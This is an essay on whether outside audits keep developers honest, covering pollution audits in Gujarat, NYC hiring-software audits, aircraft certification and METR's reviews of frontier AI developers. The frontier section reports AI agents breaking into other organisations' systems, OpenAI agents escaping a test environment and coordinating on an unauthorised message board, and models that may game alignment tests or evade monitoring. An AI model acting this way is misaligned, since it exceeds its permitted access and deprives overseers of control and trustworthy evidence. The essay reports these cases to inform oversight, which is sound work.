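There is strong evidence that outsiders can find serious faults. Different teams, using different methods, found them in products that large companies had sold for years, and several hospitals separately found faults in the sepsis model. The outsiders succeeded largely because they chose different tests. They used a more varied set of faces, measured illness instead of cost, and checked the sepsis model's performance in the hours before a doctor suspected sepsis. The developers could have run any of these tests themselves. We don't know how often outside tests find something important, because tests that find no faults may go unpublished.

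An outside test does not oblige a company to fix the faults it finds, and each company that did fix them had some other reason to act. Newspaper readers could compare Microsoft's error rates with IBM's. Epic's customers were hospitals with the data to check the model themselves. The researchers who criticised the patient-ranking algorithm brought its maker a workable alternative, and makers of medical devices answer to a regulator that can order a recall if they don't start one. Publicity and leverage therefore seem to matter a good deal, although this is partly a guess about motives. The evidence also leaves out companies that ignored audits too obscure for anyone to follow up, which probably makes repair look more common than it is. In the best-known cases the testers were university researchers, and a consultant hired by the developer may have less freedom to publish embarrassing results.

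There is almost no evidence of reduced harm, even in medicine, where hospitals routinely record deaths. Epic's new sepsis model is spreading slowly, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old version in 2025. If those that plan to switch did so on randomly chosen dates, researchers could collect some evidence by comparing hospitals that had switched with those still waiting, looking at how soon patients received antibiotics and how many died.

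## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

Epic did not choose or pay the University of Michigan researchers who tested its sepsis model. In most commercial audits, though, the company under audit picks the auditor, pays the bill and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, recommend third-party checks to prevent conflicts of interest, but a consultant who earns half her income from the company would still meet their definition of a third party. The best evidence on whether her reports would be less reliable comes from pollution audits in India.

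### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required a yearly audit of its most polluting plants. Under the normal system, a plant hires a private firm whose staff visit three times a year, measure the pollution in its water and smoke, and report to the plant and to the state regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

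Audit prices suggested that these safeguards were failing. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800). Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and both auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At such prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the reports were useless and reviewed them only cursorily.

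Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants in two industrial regions under new rules for 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant under the new rules. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

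In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers subtracted the college's reading from the auditor's and divided the result by the pollutant's standard deviation, a measure of how widely readings vary. They then averaged these scores. An auditor whose readings matched the colleges' exactly scored zero. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

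Under the normal system, auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution. When the colleges repeated the readings, they found that 59% of the plants exceeded the limit. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously between 75% and 100% of the limit, which is low enough to pass but not so low as to seem implausible.

| | Normal rules | New rules |
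|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

The new rules therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance, though some auditors evidently still understated some readings. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules, so better auditors don't explain the change.

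About six months after the last audits, technicians measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new rules. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a fall of that size would be about 61 milligrams per litre. The average at these plants was 191 and the legal limit was 30, so a plant could cut its pollution substantially and still break the law. The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

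Part of the estimated fall in pollution depends on a few very dirty plants under the normal rules. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the overall fall shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They had reason to think the extreme readings were genuine, because these plants had long records of violations.

The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because of how the regulator penalized violations. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened to close it or cut off its power in over 70% of cases. It did so in under 10% of cases for plants less than 1.5 times over the limit, so reporting accurately carried little risk for them.

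This is stronger evidence than any AI audit has yet produced, because the researchers measured how a change in auditing affected pollution itself, though they did not count illnesses. They introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as accuracy pay began, which suggests that this pay helped. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate, even at plants under the normal rules, perhaps because they realised they might be checked there too. Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little, since an auditor whom nobody checks can take the money and still report inaccurately.

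Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and that the benefit of lower pollution was $7,300, though their cost estimate is incomplete and the value of cleaner water is hard to estimate. They warn that results could weaken after two years if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

### More inspections of the wrong plants

A regulator could try to avoid the problem of paid auditors by sending its own inspectors more often. The same researchers tested this in Gujarat in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). They doubled the inspection rate for some plants and chose at random where the extra visits went, but compliance rose only slightly.

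Duflo and colleagues attribute the weak effect to poor targeting. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In simulations, the inspections it chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. But the regulator had poor information about which plants polluted most, so better monitoring would have cut emissions further. Honest audits could supply some of that information.

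Random inspections reduced injuries in California, but in Gujarat a random visit was likely to find a plant whose violations were too small to bring a serious penalty. An AI regulator might therefore use random checks to learn how common a fault is and send most of its inspectors where it already suspects one.

### When the applicant does the checking

*AI Fails*, by Rotner and colleagues at MITRE, offered the Energy Star label as a model for certifying AI. In 2010 that label relied largely on manufacturers' own claims. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, invented four companies and applied for the label for 20 products that did not exist, including a petrol-powered alarm clock (GAO, *Energy Star Program*, 2010). The programme certified 15 of them, rejected two and never replied about the other three, according to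 The Day's *GAO gets Energy Star approval for phony products*. Real companies asked to buy two of the certified products.

Officials agreed that the programme relied on self-certification, but said that tests of products already on sale kept standards up. GAO did not examine those tests, though it noted that earlier official reports had found the programme's controls inadequate. Its investigation showed that a fraudulent company could easily get the label, but not how many genuine products fell short of their claims.

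Since 2011 Energy Star has required manufacturers to have products tested in a recognised laboratory and certified by an approved outside certifier. The programme had therefore already stopped relying on manufacturers' own claims when Rotner and colleagues recommended it. But manufacturers still choose and pay the certifier, just as plants chose and paid their auditors under Gujarat's normal system. Certifiers must also retest a share of the products on sale each year, which is the main protection against lenient certification.

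In aircraft certification, the people doing the checking can be even closer to the manufacturer. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, lets some of Boeing's employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. Boeing selects and pays these employees. The arrangement saves the FAA from hiring thousands of engineers and uses people who know the aircraft well. It came under scrutiny after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading led new flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly.

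An international panel of aviation authorities reported in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about this software, and been too little involved in reviewing it, to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing staff who did the FAA's work. In 2020 the House transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator, a delay he considered catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA, and so had divided loyalties, knew about the result but did not tell the agency.

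The inquiries show that technical knowledge is of limited use to a regulator when the people who have it answer to the company. But the case doesn't prove that delegation causes crashes. The FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades while flying became much safer, and its own engineers might have missed the fault if Boeing had given them the same incomplete information. After the crashes, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individuals whom manufacturers select, and introduced fines for interfering with their work.

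### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers that use this software must hire an independent auditor every year to compare how the software treats people of different sexes and racial groups. They must also publish a summary of the audit on their website and tell applicants about the software.

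The employer largely decides whether the law applies. The city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two employers use the same product, only one that admits to giving the score this much weight needs an audit.

The main result of an audit is the impact ratio, which divides a group's success rate by the rate of the most successful group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software.

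In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for the required documents as if they were applying for jobs. The students spent up to half an hour on each of 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell graduates or offered well-known internships.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
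| With none at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the 95% of employers without a published audit are breaking the law. An employer might not use such software, might have decided that the law doesn't apply, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

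In the audits that employers published, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Some of the auditors they interviewed said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then refused to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the software.

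Employers have a financial reason not to publish their audit results. Failing to publish can cost up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, but a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a much more expensive lawsuit.

A later study complicates the idea that employers publish only good news. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits from the law's first 16 months and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Each audit reports many ratios, so this can happen even when few of them are low. But the audits were poor. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, sometimes for more people than the audit counted. At least one auditor had tested software with applicant scores from a random number generator, which cannot show how the software treats real people.

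Gerchick and colleagues also found that only 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023 were followed by a new report in 2024, and that nearly all of the 13 employers or vendors kept the same auditor. They may have been rewarding leniency or avoiding the trouble of finding someone new. Comparing even two years of reports was difficult because the city keeps no central register and some companies replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address.

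The city did little to enforce the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's efforts in December 2025 and called them "ineffective". The city's consumer protection department examined 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible ones, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article on a technology vendor's blog. The department received just two complaints. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city about the law, operators directed only three correctly.

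The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells bias audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement. Local Law 144 was still in effect in August 2026, when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) described it in a note for employers. Another law, the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026), requires a study of how hiring algorithms and similar tools affect employees. The study may provide the first official evidence on harm.

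We can't isolate the effect of letting employers choose their auditors from New York's experience, because all of them do. The biggest weaknesses there are that employers can decide they need no auditor and that truthful reports can go unseen. Assigning auditors at random would do little about either. Gujarat had a milder version of the first problem. About 30% of the plants in the study filed no audit, often claiming that they were exempt, even though the official penalty was closure.

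### Can reputation keep a paid auditor honest?

Companies also choose and pay their auditors in financial accounting, and defenders of this arrangement argue that reputation and liability keep auditors honest. Suppose a lenient report would keep a client worth $100,000. An audit firm that stands to lose $50 million in other business if someone exposes the report should refuse unless the chance of exposure is below one in 500. A small firm with $500,000 to lose might accept a risk of almost one in five.

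Duflo and colleagues accept part of this argument. They think a market with a few large audit firms gives auditors better incentives than one with many small firms, and they found some evidence that accurate auditors could charge more even in Gujarat. But they doubt that reputation is enough without a regulator. They cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. In the United States, an oversight body has regulated the financial auditors of listed companies since 2002, deciding who may do the work, investigating auditors and setting fines.

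Letting clients keep their auditor also saves the time a new one would need to learn the company's accounts. An AI auditor has to learn how a company collects its data, what its model does and how staff use the results, and much of that effort would be wasted if the auditor changed every year. For complex work, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for several years, which would avoid most of that waste while still preventing the company from choosing its own auditor.

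Reputation and liability work only if someone eventually discovers a bad audit. When a company with healthy-looking accounts goes bankrupt, investors ask who signed them. A rejected job applicant usually can't tell that the software was biased, let alone that an auditor missed it. In New York, Gerchick and colleagues found audits by 11 firms, three of which produced more than half of the reports. The market is fairly concentrated, but nobody repeats the firms' measurements, so a careful auditor can't prove that its work is better. The law also places its duties on employers, who risk a lawsuit if they publish a bad result, and sets no penalty for auditors who overlook one.

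Company-paid audits are therefore easiest to defend when errors come to light and the auditor faces consequences for them. Few AI audits now meet those conditions. The safeguards that could replace them also have drawbacks.

| Safeguard | Evidence that it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning the auditor | Good as part of Gujarat's package, untested alone | Auditors must get to know unfamiliar companies |
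| Central payment | Good as part of the package, probably weak alone | A levy or public money, and realistic fees: 45,000 rupees in Gujarat against a market price of 24,000 |
| Repeat checks | Good as part of the package, with tentative signs of a separate effect | A second measurement of a sample, by people independent of the auditor |
| Pay for accuracy | Reports became less lenient when it began | No rise in average pay, but it requires repeat checks |
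| Publication | Companies improved face software after a public audit, but New York employers withheld results | Legal risk for honest companies, unless the law protects them |
| Penalties | Plants facing the harshest penalties cut pollution most | Enforcement staff, and a stronger motive to claim exemption |

An AI regulator that could add only one thing to company-paid audits should probably choose repeat checks. Paying auditors for accuracy is impossible without them, and they would give auditors a reputation to protect. They should also be cheaper for software than for factories. Gujarat's colleges had to send people to take new samples. A second AI auditor could rerun a test on a saved copy of the model and the original data, if the law required companies to keep both.

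## Can outsiders check the developers of the most advanced models?

Frontier developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are much harder to check than makers of hiring software, where an auditor can rerun a colleague's test on a saved copy of the model. These frontier developers keep most of the relevant evidence secret and replace their models within months. The failure that worries many researchers most, a powerful AI that escapes human control, has not yet caused a disaster, so nobody can compare disaster rates at audited and unaudited companies.

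### What an outside assessment involves

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that private auditors verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and judge the developer's systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of a model, unintended behaviour, theft of a model or of users' data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

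An auditor would examine the company as well as the model. Testing a chatbot does not reveal whether anyone reads the alerts from the system that monitors it. A model can also do harm before it goes on sale, because the developer's own staff use it.

For this work, the auditor needs access to staff, the model's inner workings, its training process, records of safety decisions, and figures on how the company divides its computing power. Some of this is so sensitive that only part of the audit team might see it, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own tests instead of confirming the ones the company picked. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Its board would get the full report, while the public might get a summary or a version with the secrets removed.

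Each opinion would carry one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how far the auditor had to take the company's word.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides, mainly about one system | The best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More secret information, fewer of the company's own statements, and a look at risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
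| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Only AAL-4 rules out significant deception, so a developer determined to mislead its auditor might succeed today. An auditor's opinion would list its assumptions and lapse when one stopped being true, because a change to a model can make a finding misleading within days.

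Some of the people who wrote the paper work for organisations that would gain from wider auditing, including METR, which assesses frontier developers, and UL Solutions, which sells product testing and certification. That doesn't make the plan wrong, but the levels are a proposal, and nobody seems to have measured how many more faults an auditor finds at AAL-2 than at AAL-1.

### How much an auditor needs to see

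Developers resist giving auditors deep access to their models because it could expose trade secrets. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether an auditor can make up for limited access with more test queries or computing power. They trained small neural networks to do the auditor's job and varied access, queries and computing power across three tasks. Access ranged from the model's answers alone to its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between question and answer.

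| Auditor's task | Models under audit | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Queries and computing power |
| Detect whether the developer passed off the response to a different input as the real one | 1,500 small classifiers | Access, above all to the early hidden layers |
| Detect lies by a language model | Four large language models | A first look inside the model; queries and computing power helped modestly |

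The first result follows from ordinary statistics. If a model approves about half the people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference between their approval rates is 10 percentage points with 50 test cases per group and one point with 5,000. The second task is different because a dishonest developer controls the answers, and an auditor who sees nothing else has little to compare them with.

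Auditors also need many tests to detect rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, an auditor who runs 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of missing it. She would need to run about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Both figures assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that a developer unwilling to give an auditor access to a model's internals could bargain by offering more queries instead. But their experiments can't establish how many queries would be enough at a frontier developer, because the classifiers were tiny and the researchers knew the right answers in advance. More access did not always help the auditor with kinds of lies it had not trained on, though more computing power did. Auditors of frontier models mostly face this harder case, since they don't know what form a new model's deception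 would take.

### What METR found

Several of the most detailed outside checks so far come from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. METR says its past partners include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have also given it access to models and free tokens (the units in which companies meter AI use).

In February and March 2026, METR examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Each company shared its most capable internal models, including the raw text in which the models reason before they answer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR thought the agents could not yet have made one hard to shut down, but expected that to change substantially within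 months.

METR has also reviewed the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough. In one section of the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from models automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but judged the evidence inadequate. The evidence included a survey of staff who used the model, which METR criticised for its small sample and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". In a survey of 20 people, one such mistake would shift the result by five percentage points. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

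The pattern recurred with Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which argued that the risk from misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, was low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Their check was fairly light, since they worked only from the company's internal report.

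Reassurance based on a model's weak capabilities no longer holds when a stronger model arrives, and METR's next assessment found that stronger models were arriving faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's main index of capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

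Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since publishing methods for faster progress could increase the risk METR was there to assess, but it is also a commercial one. METR could at least publish a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing.

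The access revealed a gap between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August the company told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. Anthropic's public sentence was true on its central estimate, but "roughly two" would have told readers more.

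### What changed afterwards

Some of these checks led to corrections. After METR criticised the February report, it expected Anthropic to revise the public version and prepared a second review to match. In March, METR (2026) had likewise reviewed two versions of a report on the risk that the model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users' work, the version of 11 February and another it received on 3 March. Such corrections make the public record more accurate but do not change the model.

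One outside check led indirectly to the discovery of an incident. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. An evaluation partner had built the tests, and a misconfiguration connected them to the open internet, although Claude had been told it was in a simulation. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts for such cases, but in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set the scan had missed. That set contained a fourth case, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

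Here the prospect of an outside reader helped before she had read anything. The episode is also a warning about outside testing, because all four incidents happened in tests that an outside partner had built. METR says it has also found faults more directly, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new weaknesses.

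The reviews may also have influenced a more important decision. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but found it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed its early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic wrote in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress. It cited its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not anything it had observed in current models. METR's finding might have hastened the announcement, or Anthropic might have been about to make it anyway.

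METR's reviews of the risk reports came too late to affect the release of the models they covered. The review of the February report appeared in May, when Claude Opus 4.6 was already on sale. The November review came nearly four months after the date of the models it examined. If Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, they improved as much in that time as they once would have in about seven months. To influence a release, assessors would need access to a model before the company decides to use it, and enough time to object.

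### Who controls the check

A company that invites an assessor usually decides what the assessor may see and publish. These terms have varied considerably within one year.

| METR's check | Access | Company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies, February to March | Internal models and secret information | Could leave silently or redact its own information, but not block the report |
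| Anthropic's misalignment argument, October | The company's internal risk report | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| Speed-up at Anthropic, November | Internal data and staff interviews | Could redact secret information; removed most of the key evidence |

The four-company study is harder to interpret because any participant could have left before approving the use of its secret information, and readers would not have learned why. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with companies affected its judgement about which redactions to challenge. Auditors rarely admit such things, and these admissions suggest that an assessor can feel pressure from a company even without taking a fee.

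OpenAI kept tighter control over an investigation in August, after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had coordinated over several days on an unauthorised message board. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research carried out the investigation, published as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything not already public.

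Anthropic has since offered outside evaluators better terms. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Dmytro Syzov's report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026). Anthropic gave up the right to veto what they publish. It can still require redactions in set categories, such as customer data and details of how it designs its models, but METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

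Anthropic compares this arrangement to placing government examiners inside large banks. The access is comparable, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, as Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. Gyges also thinks METR is too small and too close to the people it checks. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts some employees of AI companies, and that some of its staff have strong social ties to such employees, which might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

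METR's record is some evidence against the charge of leniency. In 2026, METR said publicly three times that Anthropic's evidence or public statements fell short, and Anthropic kept working with METR each time. This record doesn't show how Anthropic would react to a finding that blocked a major product launch.

### What the rules require

Government rules could replace a company's goodwill with a duty, but most of them don't yet do so.

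| Rule | Starts | Outside check on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | No annual audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | No annual audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| White House accord | Agreed in September 2026 | Hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 |

California's law requires large developers to publish the framework they use to manage serious risks. It lets the companies design their own safety practices and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wrote with 12 colleagues, defends this approach as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules. Singer and colleagues concede that California will have to build up its supply of capable assessors. One of the writers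 has since joined Anthropic and one of their advisers has joined OpenAI, so both now have a stake in how the law treats developers.

New York's law also relies on published frameworks. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, as The Paypers (2026) reports in *New York RAISE Act*. That is less than 0.2% of any covered developer's annual revenue. Both states also require companies to report serious incidents.

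Illinois went further and became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The requirement doesn't take effect until 2028, which gives auditors time to hire and train people. By then, the models they audit will be far more capable than those METR reviewed in 2026.

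The White House accord applies sooner but is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to it in September, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. In early December the companies accepted deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by the end of that month each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date.

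The auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, which is the first rung of the evidence ladder. New York City's law on hiring software is a discouraging precedent, because it had both a deadline and fines, yet few employers published an audit.

Nobody has settled who would judge these auditors, either. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the financial auditors of listed US companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and government would approve its standards. They also propose tiered certificates for auditors and a rule that government agencies buy only from developers that undergo audits. Manheim and colleagues have likewise argued for boards to set audit standards. Unlike the accord's deadline or METR's good intentions, such a body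 could stop developers from seeking out a lenient auditor.

The market it would oversee is still forming. Besides METR, Anthropic works with SecureBio and with Accenture, a consultancy that may see audits as a new line of business. It is also in early talks with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that access, expertise and repeatable tests all matter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). She is probably right, though her employer would benefit if developers hired more evaluators with its kind of expertise.

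### Auditing before there are standards

Supporters of the current checks argue that imperfect information is better than none. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions in the November assessment but accepted them as a condition of getting it at all. He writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the assessment led many people to expect faster progress, and he suggests that Congress demand the full version. The supporters have the better case on this narrow point, because METR gave the public an outsider's estimate based on internal data. Anthropic had published only its own estimates, including one about six weeks earlier of a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

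A harder objection comes from Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment tests, but their training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. If so, an auditor who confirmed every score would still not know whether the models pose that risk.

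Cotra's objection is also a reason not to write detailed audit standards too early, since auditors would then have to apply methods that researchers may soon discard. The objection is weaker against checks on plain facts, because an auditor does not need a theory of misalignment to count survey answers correctly, find out whether a test was connected to the internet, or compare a company's public statement with its private one. METR's clearest successes were checks of this kind.

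Auditors need specific claims to test. Cotra notes that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Suppose a developer stated that its monitoring catches at least 90% of a model's attempts to disable its own logs. An auditor could stage 200 attempts and count how many were caught. If the developer says only that the risk is low, even an auditor working inside the company with a company laptop can do little more than agree or disagree.

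## Does writing assumptions down change what is deployed?

By writing down the conditions its system depends on, a developer can give auditors specific claims to test. Engineers leave many such conditions unstated, which can lead to failures like the well-documented one on the first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket.

### A number that no longer fitted

On 4 June 1996, an Ariane 5 rocket swerved off course, broke up and exploded about 37 seconds after engine ignition began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software that had worked well on the older Ariane 4.

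Two identical units, one active and one on standby, ran this software to measure the rocket's orientation and movement. Part of the software aligned the units before lift-off. On Ariane 4, this part kept running for about the first 40 seconds of flight so that engineers could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, and the board presumed that engineers kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

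Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. The alignment software calculated a value related to that speed and tried to store it as a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The value had stayed within that limit on Ariane 4 but exceeded it on Ariane 5, so the conversion failed. The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error. The standby unit stopped first, and the active one stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The main computer then read the active unit's error data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had never happened, and air pressure tore the rocket apart.

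The engineers had known that this kind of conversion could fail, and they had protected four of the seven variables they identified as at risk. They left the other three unprotected partly to keep the unit's computer below 80% of its capacity. They reasoned that those three values were physically limited or had a large safety margin, which was true on Ariane 4 for the value that later failed. The board found no sign that anyone had checked this assumption against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

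The partners had discussed the assumption and agreed on it. But the code did not mention the reasons for it, and the sheer volume of project documents unintentionally hid it from outside reviewers. Adding more documents might have made it even harder to find. The board thought that declaring the unit's operating limits would have exposed the conflict with the new trajectory. It recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software and check it against those limits. It also wanted outsiders to review "the substance of arguments, rather than check that verifications have been made".

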